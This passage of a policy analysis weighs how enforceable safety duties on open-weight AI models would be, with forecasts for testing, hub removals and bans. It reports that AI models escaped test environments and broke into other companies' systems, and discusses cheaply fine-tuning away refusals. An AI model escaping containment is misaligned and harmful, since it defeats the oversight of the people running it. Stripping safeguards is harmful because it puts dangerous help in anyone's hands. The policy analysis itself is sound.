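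Closed models have a related weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, with ten examples and less than $0.20. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights leaves the underlying vulnerability in place. MacCarthy draws the opposite lesson, that a safeguard shouldn't be left out just because it can be removed. MacCarthy's conclusion is more convincing, but the comparison with closed models is limited because OpenAI can inspect the examples a customer submits and close the account, while a company that has published its weights can do neither.

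Developers therefore cannot yet comply with a law that requires a model's refusals to survive modification, but they could comply with one that requires them to filter certain training data or to measure how dangerous the model becomes once its safeguards are removed. Developers now report little of this work. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned selecting data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only gpt-oss reported results from adversarial fine-tuning done before release, and none mentioned training to resist tampering. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it, but a legal duty would probably change what many of them do.

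### Suppliers outside the law's reach

A foreign host can carry a modified copy of a regulated model, or a foreign developer can release an equivalent that nobody tested. The second has already happened. After OpenAI tested gpt-oss and judged it safe enough to publish, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

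A capability can also spread without anyone copying the model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, soon got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. They were searching code in which Mythos had already found flaws, which may have made the task easier. Still, the episode supports the institute's view that restricting access to one model does not necessarily restrict access to its capabilities.

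Gomes also argues that restrictions can make matters worse. If people cannot get a model openly, they may turn to informal channels, foreign services or their own computers, where nobody can audit what they do. The evidence is indirect. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The chip case shows that people evade controls on hardware, but not how much of the restricted trade continues as a result. The survey concerns public services, which usually keep records that someone could audit. Neither example compares the use of open-weight models before and after a restriction.

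Gomes also concedes that access limits and export controls can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but displacement may cancel the gain if lawmakers offer no supervised alternative. Gomes's preferred alternative is to build checks into AI chips that would record large training runs in signed logs and tie the most capable models to approved machines. Old chips would keep working for years without these checks, so the plan would do little about a model that already runs on a home computer.

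MacCarthy replies to Peng that a determined user still needs somewhere to get the weights and somewhere to run them, usually a hub such as Hugging Face or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would push a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies would not want to look for it. Stout points out, however, that the emergency-powers law behind many American sanctions exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Congress would probably have to pass a new law before the government could order hubs to remove a free model file.

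Even then, American law would not stop a Chinese hub from hosting the file. MacCarthy acknowledges this and proposes that the US cooperate with China, as the two countries' police already do against child-abuse networks. In his July post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might join an effort against biological weapons out of self-interest. American and Chinese experts have discussed AI and security since 2019 in a dialogue that Brookings helps run, and have explored joint action against misuse by non-state groups. But a Hoover Institution paper argues that compliance is much harder to verify for AI than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. For now, someone outside the law's reach will usually supply the non-compliant version, though that could change for the most capable models, which only a few companies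 can make.

### Finding someone to penalise

Nobody could fine every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model, and many could not pay a fine. But a few accounts supply most downloads of models without safeguards, and a hub can delete the files those accounts host. An owner who returns under another name starts without followers or links to the new account.

Companies that give others access to models are easier to hold responsible. Stout says they may be the "least-cost avoiders", an economist's term for the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. Stout uses this to argue for supervising services instead of regulating weights. It also shows that a duty can be placed on someone else even if hobbyists are hard to penalise.

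The larger a model is, the fewer people can modify it. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of the model's developer. Ordinary users rely on modified versions that others publish. For the largest models, so do many skilled developers, because they lack the hardware for fine-tuning. A regulator concerned with a frontier model therefore has fewer people and groups to watch than one might guess from the millions of files on Hugging Face, although some may be governments or criminals whom a fine would not deter.

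### Does one surviving copy mean failure?

The encryption controls weakened the standard browser but did not stop determined users. Whether a similar result would count as success for an AI law depends on whether the harm grows with the number of people who misuse a model or needs only one person with enough skill.

Suppose N people would misuse a model, a share r of them can still get it after the law takes effect, and each does an average amount of harm h. If the harm grows with the number of users, the total is

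r × N × h.

A duty that stops 70% of these people then prevents about 70% of the harm. If a single success is a catastrophe, and each person has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^(r × N).

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm. Without the duty, the risk that at least one of them does so is 63%. If the duty stops 700 of them, the risk falls to 26%, which is a large improvement but still not safe.

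The calculation assumes that everyone is equally capable. Suppose instead that ten of the 1,000 people are experts with a 1 in 10 chance each, and the other 990 have no chance at all. The risk is then 65%, and a duty that stops all 990 amateurs but none of the experts does not reduce it. The people who can do the most damage are often also best able to find a hidden copy or strip out a safeguard.

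Sexual images of real people made without their consent do more harm as more people use the models, because each additional user can create new victims. Many users would not bother to search for a model that had disappeared from the main sites. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have also become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Users uploaded some of Civitai's banned models again elsewhere, but this does not prove that the removals failed. If fewer people found the models, the removals still protected someone. The benefit is probably smaller than the fall in the number of users, because the heaviest users are the most likely to keep looking.

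With a pandemic virus, by contrast, one capable terrorist who keeps the model is just as dangerous however many law-abiding users give it up. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that nobody can detect this kind of misuse if the model runs on the user's own hardware.

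People disagree about how close current models are to this point. On a test of the practical, unwritten knowledge that laboratory biologists need, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model in August 2025. The leading models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, but MacCarthy does not say whether the instructions would have worked. Someone with correct instructions would still need materials, equipment and skill.

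Attackers also need things other than the model, which is a reason to doubt that a surviving copy makes catastrophe inevitable. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* recommends focusing on the inputs specific to each kind of attack, which may stay scarce after the models have spread. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. Such measures would not keep the duty on the model from failing, but they would limit the resulting harm.

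A duty that only delays the spread of a dangerous capability may also be worthwhile. RAND expects controls that make a model harder to obtain to delay its spread for a limited time. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute estimates that public capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most, so it prioritises making society more resilient. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, also favours using the delay to adapt over trying to prevent the spread altogether. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that limiting the spread becomes less feasible as more companies develop advanced models.

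A delay of a few months could be valuable against hacking, because defenders can use a new model to find and repair flaws before attackers have it. If a defence against a virus takes years to prepare, the same delay would help much less, even though this is the harm for which delay is most needed.

Making a new model comply may achieve very little if an equally dangerous one is already on the internet. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* notes that this depends on the user. China's government may already have powerful closed models, while a small armed group may depend on open ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, so developers cannot excuse every release by pointing to the previous one.

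The claim that one surviving copy defeats the duty is therefore false for harms that grow with use. For a catastrophe that one person could cause, the claim is close to true of duties that apply after release, such as removing copies from hubs. A duty to test before release can still work, because a developer who finds the dangerous ability in time can withhold the model, so that no copies circulate. That helps only if every developer with a comparable model also withholds it.

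### How weights differ from source code

Much of the pessimism about enforcement comes from the history of encryption. Gomes writes that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", because both are files that people can copy instantly. But the comparison fails for making a model. Young and Hudson could write an encryption library with little more than skill and time, while training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. A developer who wants to avoid a law in both countries therefore has few other places to train such a model, whereas OpenBSD could avoid US export controls on encryption by being based in Canada.

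This advantage for regulators may shrink. Amodei points out that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so a company with fewer chips can come close to the leaders. But the company still needs access to a leading model, and that model's developer can try to detect and block this access.

The files are also much larger. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) calls Moonshot's Kimi K3 the largest open-weight model. If each of its 2.8 trillion parameters needed half a byte, K3 would take up about 1.4 terabytes, and a home connection of 100 megabits a second would need about 31 hours to download it. PGP's supporters could carry 6,000 printed pages to Norway, but K3 would fill hundreds of millions of pages. A determined person would find this size inconvenient, but a volunteer who wanted to host the model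 for everyone would face a serious expense.

Running the model is harder than downloading it. At that size, K3 needs at least 14 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each, which most people would have to rent from a cloud company. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that computing power is the only realistic target for enforcement because chips, unlike software, are scarce and traceable.

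Small models don't have this dependence. Gomes gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, whose smaller models run on ordinary computers. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, so a capability that needs a data centre this year may need only a laptop a few years later. The adapters used for deepfakes are already small enough to share by torrent. Enforcing safety duties on these files would be much like enforcing rules on the source code of the 1990s.

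Publishing source code is also irreversible, but programmers can read the code to find out what it does, and the American government had years to decide that public encryption was tolerable. People may discover a model's dangerous ability only after its weights are released, perhaps because someone has used it. If legislators wait for evidence of harm, the model they want to regulate could already be beyond control.

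### Unable to enforce, or unwilling to obey?

Technical ability does not explain why some open-source communities resisted legal mandates and others did not. The ability to resist was nearly constant, because anyone could copy and change the code, but behaviour varied a great deal. Distributions could have adopted a version of systemd without the birth-date field, but none of the major ones did. FreeS/WAN kept refusing American contributions after the government had relaxed its rules. Linux's maintainers removed Russian colleagues on legal advice, although copies of the kernel were beyond any government's control.

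Developers' convictions explain some of the difference. Asking for a user's age would have taken most distributions little effort, but many developers objected to the principle, and a few people sent death threats to a developer over a patch. Developers could have ignored the encryption notice just as easily, yet it seems to have provoked no similar revolt. The notice also took less work and asked nothing of users, so the comparison doesn't show how much developers' sense of legitimacy mattered. And people who leave licence files out of their models show that a rule can be neglected without anyone objecting to it. No study has separated these motives by giving similar developers equally easy chances to evade a rule they accept and one they reject.

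If legitimacy matters, so does the argument over who would benefit from regulating open weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Trump adviser David Sacks and other critics call the scrutiny of open models potential regulatory capture, meaning that rules presented as safety measures would protect the largest companies from competition. The signatories of the July letter argue that open weights spread the benefits of AI, keep customers from depending on one supplier and let more people find flaws. They warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Nvidia, which organised the letter, also has a commercial interest, because it sells the chips that people use to run open models.

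The letter doesn't reject testing, and its signatories support protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard would be reasonable for deepfakes, where the harm is already visible, but for a pandemic it could mean acting too late to prevent it.

Amodei argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop terrorists. Anthropic proposes mandatory tests for capable models, tighter controls on selling chips to China, and action against large-scale distillation. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt from the tests.

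Techdirt (2026) objects that mandatory tests could become expensive box-ticking that only large companies can afford. It also asks why Anthropic wants action on distillation, since a test would catch a dangerous model however its developer had trained it. This is a strong point about open models. Amodei answers that distillation helps China's government approach the American frontier. Testing would not address that worry about state power. Mishcon de Reya thinks the exemption for less capable models is the right response to the charge of regulatory capture, but does not want AI companies alone to set the threshold.

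The two sides also disagree about whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web reports that American closed models refused to analyse the attacker's code, so investigators used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 actions. Amodei doubts that defenders will generally gain more, citing biology. Both sides could be right, because a security team can use a model's help within hours, while a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing.

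MacCarthy makes the most direct case for applying risk duties to open models. The Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave open models out. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor. MacCarthy argues that a business decision about how to distribute the successor should not excuse it from tests. This argument is strong for tests before release, but weaker for duties that require continued control, such as monitoring users.

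A rule's support among the organisations that would have to carry it out could matter as much as its technical design. Hugging Face, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation all signed the July letter. Any of them could do only the minimum that a testing rule required, and Hugging Face decides how hard to look for models that its own policy already forbids.

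## Forecasts for particular duties

Lawmakers could place at least six kinds of duty on people who release, modify or host open weights, and past behaviour suggests a different result for each. The forecasts below assume that the European Union or the United States has enacted the duty, with a penalty for ignoring it, and cover the first two years after it takes effect. The percentages are judgements of how likely each forecast is to come true, since there are too few cases to calculate them from. A "covered" release is one the law applies to.

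| Duty | Addressees | Closest precedent | Forecast | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification and documentation | About 270 original developers | Encryption notices (one precedent) | Developers send a notice on time for at least 80% of covered releases, with thin documents | 80% | An audit finds no timely notice for more than 20% |
| Testing before release | About 30 developers of the most capable models | Z.AI's staged release (one precedent) | Developers run the required tests on at least 75% of covered releases | 70% | More than 25% come out untested |
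| Safeguards that survive modification | The same 30 developers | systemd's fork, and many published attacks on safeguards | Within three months, someone publishes a version without refusals of at least 90% of popular models | 90% | More than 10% have no such version after three months |
| Reports or tests by fine-tuners | Makers of perhaps 40,000 derivatives a month | Licence files and model cards on Hugging Face | Fewer than 20% report their own test results, unless the hub requires it | 80% | A random sample finds that 20% or more did |
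| Screening and removal by hubs | About ten hubs | Civitai's ban (one precedent) | Total downloads of the removed models fall by at least half | 65% | Six months later, the models still have more than half of their former downloads |
| Ban on hosting or business use | Hubs, cloud companies and thousands of other businesses | Sanctions at Linux and GitHub | The three largest American cloud companies stop offering the banned models within 90 days | 85% | Any of the three still offers one after 90 days |

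### Notices and documents

Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index of notable open-weight models, lists 817 models from 270 organisations. A duty to notify the government of a release would therefore apply to a few hundred organisations, nearly all of them publicly named. If an email is enough, developers would have little reason to move abroad or publish anonymously to avoid the duty. Debian accepted the same kind of duty for encryption, but no one measured how many other projects sent their notices, so it would be hard to justify more than 80% confidence that developers would comply.

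Documentation takes more work, perhaps a week of staff time, and it can reveal things a developer would rather keep private. Voluntary disclosure has been poor. The analysis cited in *When Models Meet Users* found that 14% of models disclosed their training datasets and 18% gave information about bias. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data also fell from 79% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. A developer who fears a copyright lawsuit has good reason to describe its data vaguely.

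Most developers will probably deliver the required documents on time and put as little in them as the law's wording allows. A law that lists the exact facts to disclose would get more information from them than one that asks for a "summary".

### Testing before release

The figure of 30 developers is an assumption based on the number of companies that received the AI Office's first requests for information. Some of those companies publish no weights, and the count may leave out some smaller developers that do.

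If testing a model costs €500,000 (an invented figure) and the fine for not testing is €15 million, testing is cheaper than ignoring the duty once the chance of a fine exceeds 1 in 30. A company with customers or staff in the jurisdiction would probably put the chance higher.

The delay may bother developers more than the money. Leading open models match the results of closed ones two to five months later, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn figures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at about 4.4 months. Another four weeks would lengthen a gap of two to five months by a fifth to a half. Hugging Face (2026) also reports that interest in a new open model lasts only about six weeks on average, so a developer who waits for test results may lose the audience to a rival.

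Developers can avoid the testing duty by selling access to a model without publishing its weights, or by excluding the territory, as Meta and Tencent have done. There is about a 60% chance that at least one of the ten most-downloaded developers will do this within two years and give the duty as a reason. These releases would not count as covered, so the testing rate could be high even if fewer open-weight models were available in the territory. The main precedent, Z.AI's decision to test GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights, was voluntary, so it is weak evidence of how a developer that doesn't want to test would respond.

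Lawmakers would also have to decide who counts as the original developer. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters are built on Chinese models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's mid-year report. If a duty applied only to original developers, it would exempt the American companies behind these releases, which a regulator could easily reach, and fall on Chinese companies that the regulator might not be able to reach.

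### Safeguards that survive modification

No developer can yet comply with this duty, because fine-tuning undoes every known method of making a model refuse. Developers could pass a weak official test, withhold the weights or argue that they had done what was technically possible. Most would probably choose the test if the regulator offered one.

Meanwhile, other people would keep publishing versions of popular models with the refusals removed. For this forecast, a popular model is one with at least 100,000 downloads in its first month. The most likely exceptions are the largest models, which few people have the hardware to modify. Confidence is high because several independent research teams have broken these safeguards and uploaders already publish hundreds of such versions a month.

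systemd's fork is a good precedent for how easily one person can remove a required feature, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict adoption. The fork needed distributions to adopt it, whereas someone who wants a model without refusals can download it directly.

Developers would be more likely to comply with a narrower duty to filter text about biological weapons out of their training data, because they already have a cheap way to do it. About 70% of covered developers would probably comply, though confidence in that figure is only about 60% because it depends on one line of research. The forecast would be wrong if an audit showed that fewer than half of covered developers had filtered their training data.

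### Reports by fine-tuners

According to The AI Wire's figures, the number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in about seven months of 2026, or roughly 76,000 a month. Some of these were original models, so the number of derivatives was lower. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count for one family, Alibaba's Qwen, which gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day, or about 6,000 a month. The number of new derivatives across all families should be between about 6,000 and 76,000 a month.

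The estimate needs four assumptions:

1. Hugging Face receives 40,000 derivatives a month.
2. A fine-tuner spends three hours testing each one and writing the report.
3. An official spends one hour reading each report.
4. The regulator has 36 reviewers, as many staff as the AI Office's model evaluation unit had in August 2026. Each has 130 working hours a month and no other duties.

Fine-tuners would then spend 120,000 hours a month on reports. Officials would need 40,000 hours to read them and would have

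36 × 130 = 4,680 hours.

They could read about 12% of the reports. Reading all of them would take 308 reviewers, and the Qwen derivatives alone would take 46.

The second assumption matters most to the fine-tuner. If the three hours are worth $120 and the fine is $5,000, ignoring the duty is cheaper unless the chance of a fine exceeds about 1 in 42. Officials who cannot read the reports they receive will seldom look for missing ones. A fine-tuner who is still worried could publish under a new username, use another hub or share the file privately.

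A threshold based on downloads changes the result. The next table is based on the same assumptions, plus the assumption that derivatives are as likely as other models to become popular.

| Derivatives that need a report | Reports a month | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 40,000 | 308 |
| Those with at least 200 downloads | 5,760 | 44 |
| The most-downloaded 1.5% | 600 | 5 |
| Those that enter a weekly top 200 | 44 | Fewer than 1 |

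The second and third rows use figures from The AI Wire, which reports that 14.4% of models have at least 200 downloads and that the top 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that a much higher share, about 45%, have at least 200 downloads, which would mean roughly 18,000 reports a month. By either count, a 200-download threshold would produce too many reports for 36 reviewers. If the threshold covered only the top 1.5% of models, they could spend almost eight hours on each report.

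The last row comes from the same study's lists of the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Together the lists contained 2,875 different models, which accounted for 49.6% of downloads. After the first week, an average of 44 new models a month entered the lists. In its spring report, Hugging Face gives the same 49.6% as the share of only 200 models, apparently because it mistook one week's list for all 265. The hub has grown since 2020, so the monthly average is probably above 44 now, but even 440 a month would be manageable.

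Download counts exaggerate how much a threshold covers. The sentence-analysis model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, many of them presumably automatic. Models like this account for much of the 99.2% but pose little danger.

Popularity is also a poor measure of risk. A download threshold would exempt a model that had only ten downloads, though it might help one person make a weapon. If a model passed the threshold in its third week and its fine-tuner had a month to report, the report would come after most users had lost interest. Some fine-tuners would release several copies of a model to keep each one below the threshold.

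A regulator could reduce the first problem by also requiring reports on any model advertised as having no safeguards. Uploaders were publishing about 338 such models a month in early 2026. Adding them to the 600 popular derivatives gives 938 reports, which leaves about five hours to review each. The makers of these models are the least likely to file, so the hub would have to flag missing reports. Many makers would also stop advertising what they had done, which would make the models harder for both ordinary users and officials to find.

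The forecast that fewer than 20% would report their own results is based on how people treat licence texts and model cards. Several studies found similar behaviour, but nearly all of their evidence about models comes from Hugging Face, and people on Civitai or a Chinese hub may behave differently. If the hub refused uploads without a report, at least 80% would probably supply something, and software would write much of it. 凤凰网 reports that about one in seven of the repositories created on Hugging Face in September 2026 came from a client that identified itself as an AI agent. An agent can both fill in a form and run a standard test, so automated reports could have some value, but only if the regulator specified the test.

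### Screening, removal and identity checks

About ten hubs would have this duty, counting the eight in the *Monet* survey and a few others. Hugging Face alone has more than 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, so most of the screening would have to be automatic. Checking new files against a list of banned ones takes little work, but judging an unfamiliar model takes more because someone has to run it.

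A small hub can block users in a country that imposes a mandate, as Civitai did in Britain, or move to a more lenient country. Hugging Face has too many business customers to do either easily, so it would probably comply and remove some lawful models too. Hosts have removed more than they had to several times before, as when GitHub took down more Tornado Cash code than sanctions required.

The forecast that downloads would fall by at least half rests almost entirely on Civitai's ban, and no one recorded how many people followed the models to other sites. To test the forecast, researchers would need each model's monthly downloads from before the removal and a search for copies on every public hub six months later. They would miss files shared by torrent or in private groups, so the measured fall would overstate the real one.

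Identity checks would probably cause more evasion than removals would, because they affect people who want nothing illegal. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, and many already accept a mild version of these checks. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that models requiring users to agree to terms or share information accounted for about 3.6% of downloads that year. If a law required checks only for uploaders or for the most dangerous models, the large hubs would probably comply without losing many users.

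If the law required every downloader to prove their identity, hubs that complied would probably lose more than 10% of their downloads to sites that didn't. Confidence in this forecast is only 55% because the closest precedents are age checks on social media and pornography sites, whose users are a different group with different reasons to hide their identity.

### A ban on hosting or business use

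Mozilla's report says that Washington considered a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. CEPS objects that a European ban would amount to enforcing a licence restriction on a file that spreads through mirrors, torrents and repositories in many countries. This is a good reason to expect private use to continue, but a weaker objection to a ban aimed at companies, which have auditors, contracts and seizable assets. More than 30% of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts on Hugging Face.

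Compliance could be expensive for these companies. In a software-engineering test that 凤凰网 describes, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99, while Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. A company with 100,000 such tasks a month would pay about $940,000 more each month if it had to switch from GLM-5.3 to Claude Fable 5. It could reduce this extra cost by choosing an open model that the ban did not cover.

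The easiest way to avoid the duty would be to use a renamed derivative without mentioning its origin, as Cursor did, apparently by mistake. Inspectors would have trouble proving where a heavily modified model came from. The forecast therefore covers only the models that the largest cloud companies openly offer, which anyone can check in their catalogues.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have far more to lose from a federal penalty than from dropping a few models. Linux and GitHub complied with sanctions, but those cases involved dealings with particular people or places and don't show what companies would do about a file they already had. Khawam argues that export controls on open weights can still work at the right chokepoints. For very large models, cloud companies are the most plausible chokepoints because few businesses can run such models on their own machines.

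### How drafting would change the forecasts

How a law defines a derivative could double the number of people and organizations it covers. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, while Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. Much of the confusion over what counts concerns repackaging. According to The AI Wire, Qwen had published only 54 of the 28,531 Qwen models converted to GGUF, a format for running models on home computers. These conversions equal almost a fifth of Hugging Face's count. They don't normally change what a model will do, so a law that required their makers only to include a copy of the original's safety information would spare them a pointless test. If the law left their duties unclear, some makers would stop publishing conversions out of fear, and the rest would get used to ignoring it.

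The fine-tuner forecast depends more than any other on how much work compliance takes. Suppose the upload form copied the parent model's safety information, ran a standard test on the hub's computers and asked the fine-tuner to confirm the result. Compliance might then take five minutes instead of three hours, and the expected share of fine-tuners with a test result would rise from under 20% to over 80%. The hub would probably have to pay for the computing power, and would then lobby for a high threshold. Popular models would need the least help. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the model cards of the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher for quality than those of the 1,000 least-downloaded.

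Early consultation would probably help most with hubs, because there are few of them and their engineers know which checks software can do. There is little evidence that consultation improves compliance. California's exemption for open-source operating systems removed the duty, so it doesn't show that developers would have accepted a better version of the duty. Consulting developers before enactment might raise the expected rate of testing from 75% to 80%, mainly by catching requirements that nobody can meet. It wouldn't change the forecast on surviving safeguards much, because that depends on a technical problem.

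Exemptions can undo these forecasts. If lawmakers copied California's approach and exempted anyone who publishes under an open-source licence, the testing duty would miss models such as GLM-5.2, and other developers could switch to the MIT licence to escape it. An exemption based on computing power, as in the AI Act's rule for modifiers, would miss people who strip out safeguards, because doing so takes very little computing power. Exempting small, unpopular derivatives unless their makers remove safeguards would leave most hobbyists alone and still cover the files that do the most harm. However, fine-tuners who weakened a model by accident would often not know whether they were exempt, so this exemption would work only if the hub ran the test for them.
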